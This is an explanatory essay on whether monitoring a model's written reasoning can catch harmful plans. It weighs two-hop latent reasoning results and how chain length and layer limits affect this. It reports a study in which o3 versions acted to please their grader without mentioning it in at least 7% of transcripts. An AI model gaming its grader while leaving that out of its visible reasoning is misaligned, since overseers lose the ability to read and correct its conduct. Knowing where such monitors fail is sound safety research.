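If a model has to write out its reasoning to do something harmful, people or other models can read it and intervene. Failures on two-hop questions seemed to support the hope that models would need to write out such reasoning. In the argument Balesni and colleagues set out, a model that can't combine two simple facts without writing out the steps probably can't do the much longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm without writing it out either.

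The failure isn't general, which undermines the argument. Llama could combine an invented fact with a real one, and Gemini 3 Pro answered most of Greenblatt's two-hop questions without written steps.

Balesni and colleagues also doubt that trivia is a good stand-in for the reasoning that matters. To look up a singer's mother, a model must retrieve two facts from its parameters. A model looking for a flaw in how it is scored may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, or may have learned them well enough to recall them easily. In their experiments, models did better when the facts were in the prompt. Failure on trivia could therefore make models look safer than they are, and success on trivia also doesn't show that a model can plan something harmful without writing anything down.

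Rising latent accuracy could matter more for long chains than two-hop scores suggest. If every connection between facts is equally likely to succeed, the chances of completing a ten-hop chain, which has nine connections, are

at 60% per connection: 0.6⁹ ≈ 1%
at 90% per connection: 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%.

Two-hop accuracy rises by half, while ten-hop accuracy rises almost fortyfold. On longer chains, real models have done worse than this rule predicts, probably because they run out of layers. That limit is now a better reason than two-hop failure to expect models to write out long reasoning, but it isn't fixed. GPT-6 Astra seems to manage four or five hops, and a network that reuses its layers has more steps available. The limit also doesn't apply to conclusions already stored during training, which a model can recall in one step.

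Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may leave out what influenced its decision. Højmark and colleagues used tests designed to reveal whether a model is trying to please its grader. They found that two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted this way without mentioning the grader.

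Reading a model's reasoning is still useful, since models do much better on many hard tasks when they can write out their steps. But we can't tell from two-hop scores how much a reader would miss. Balesni and colleagues recommend measuring that directly, by having AI agents attempt realistic tasks and checking whether another model monitoring their chain of thought catches misbehavior.
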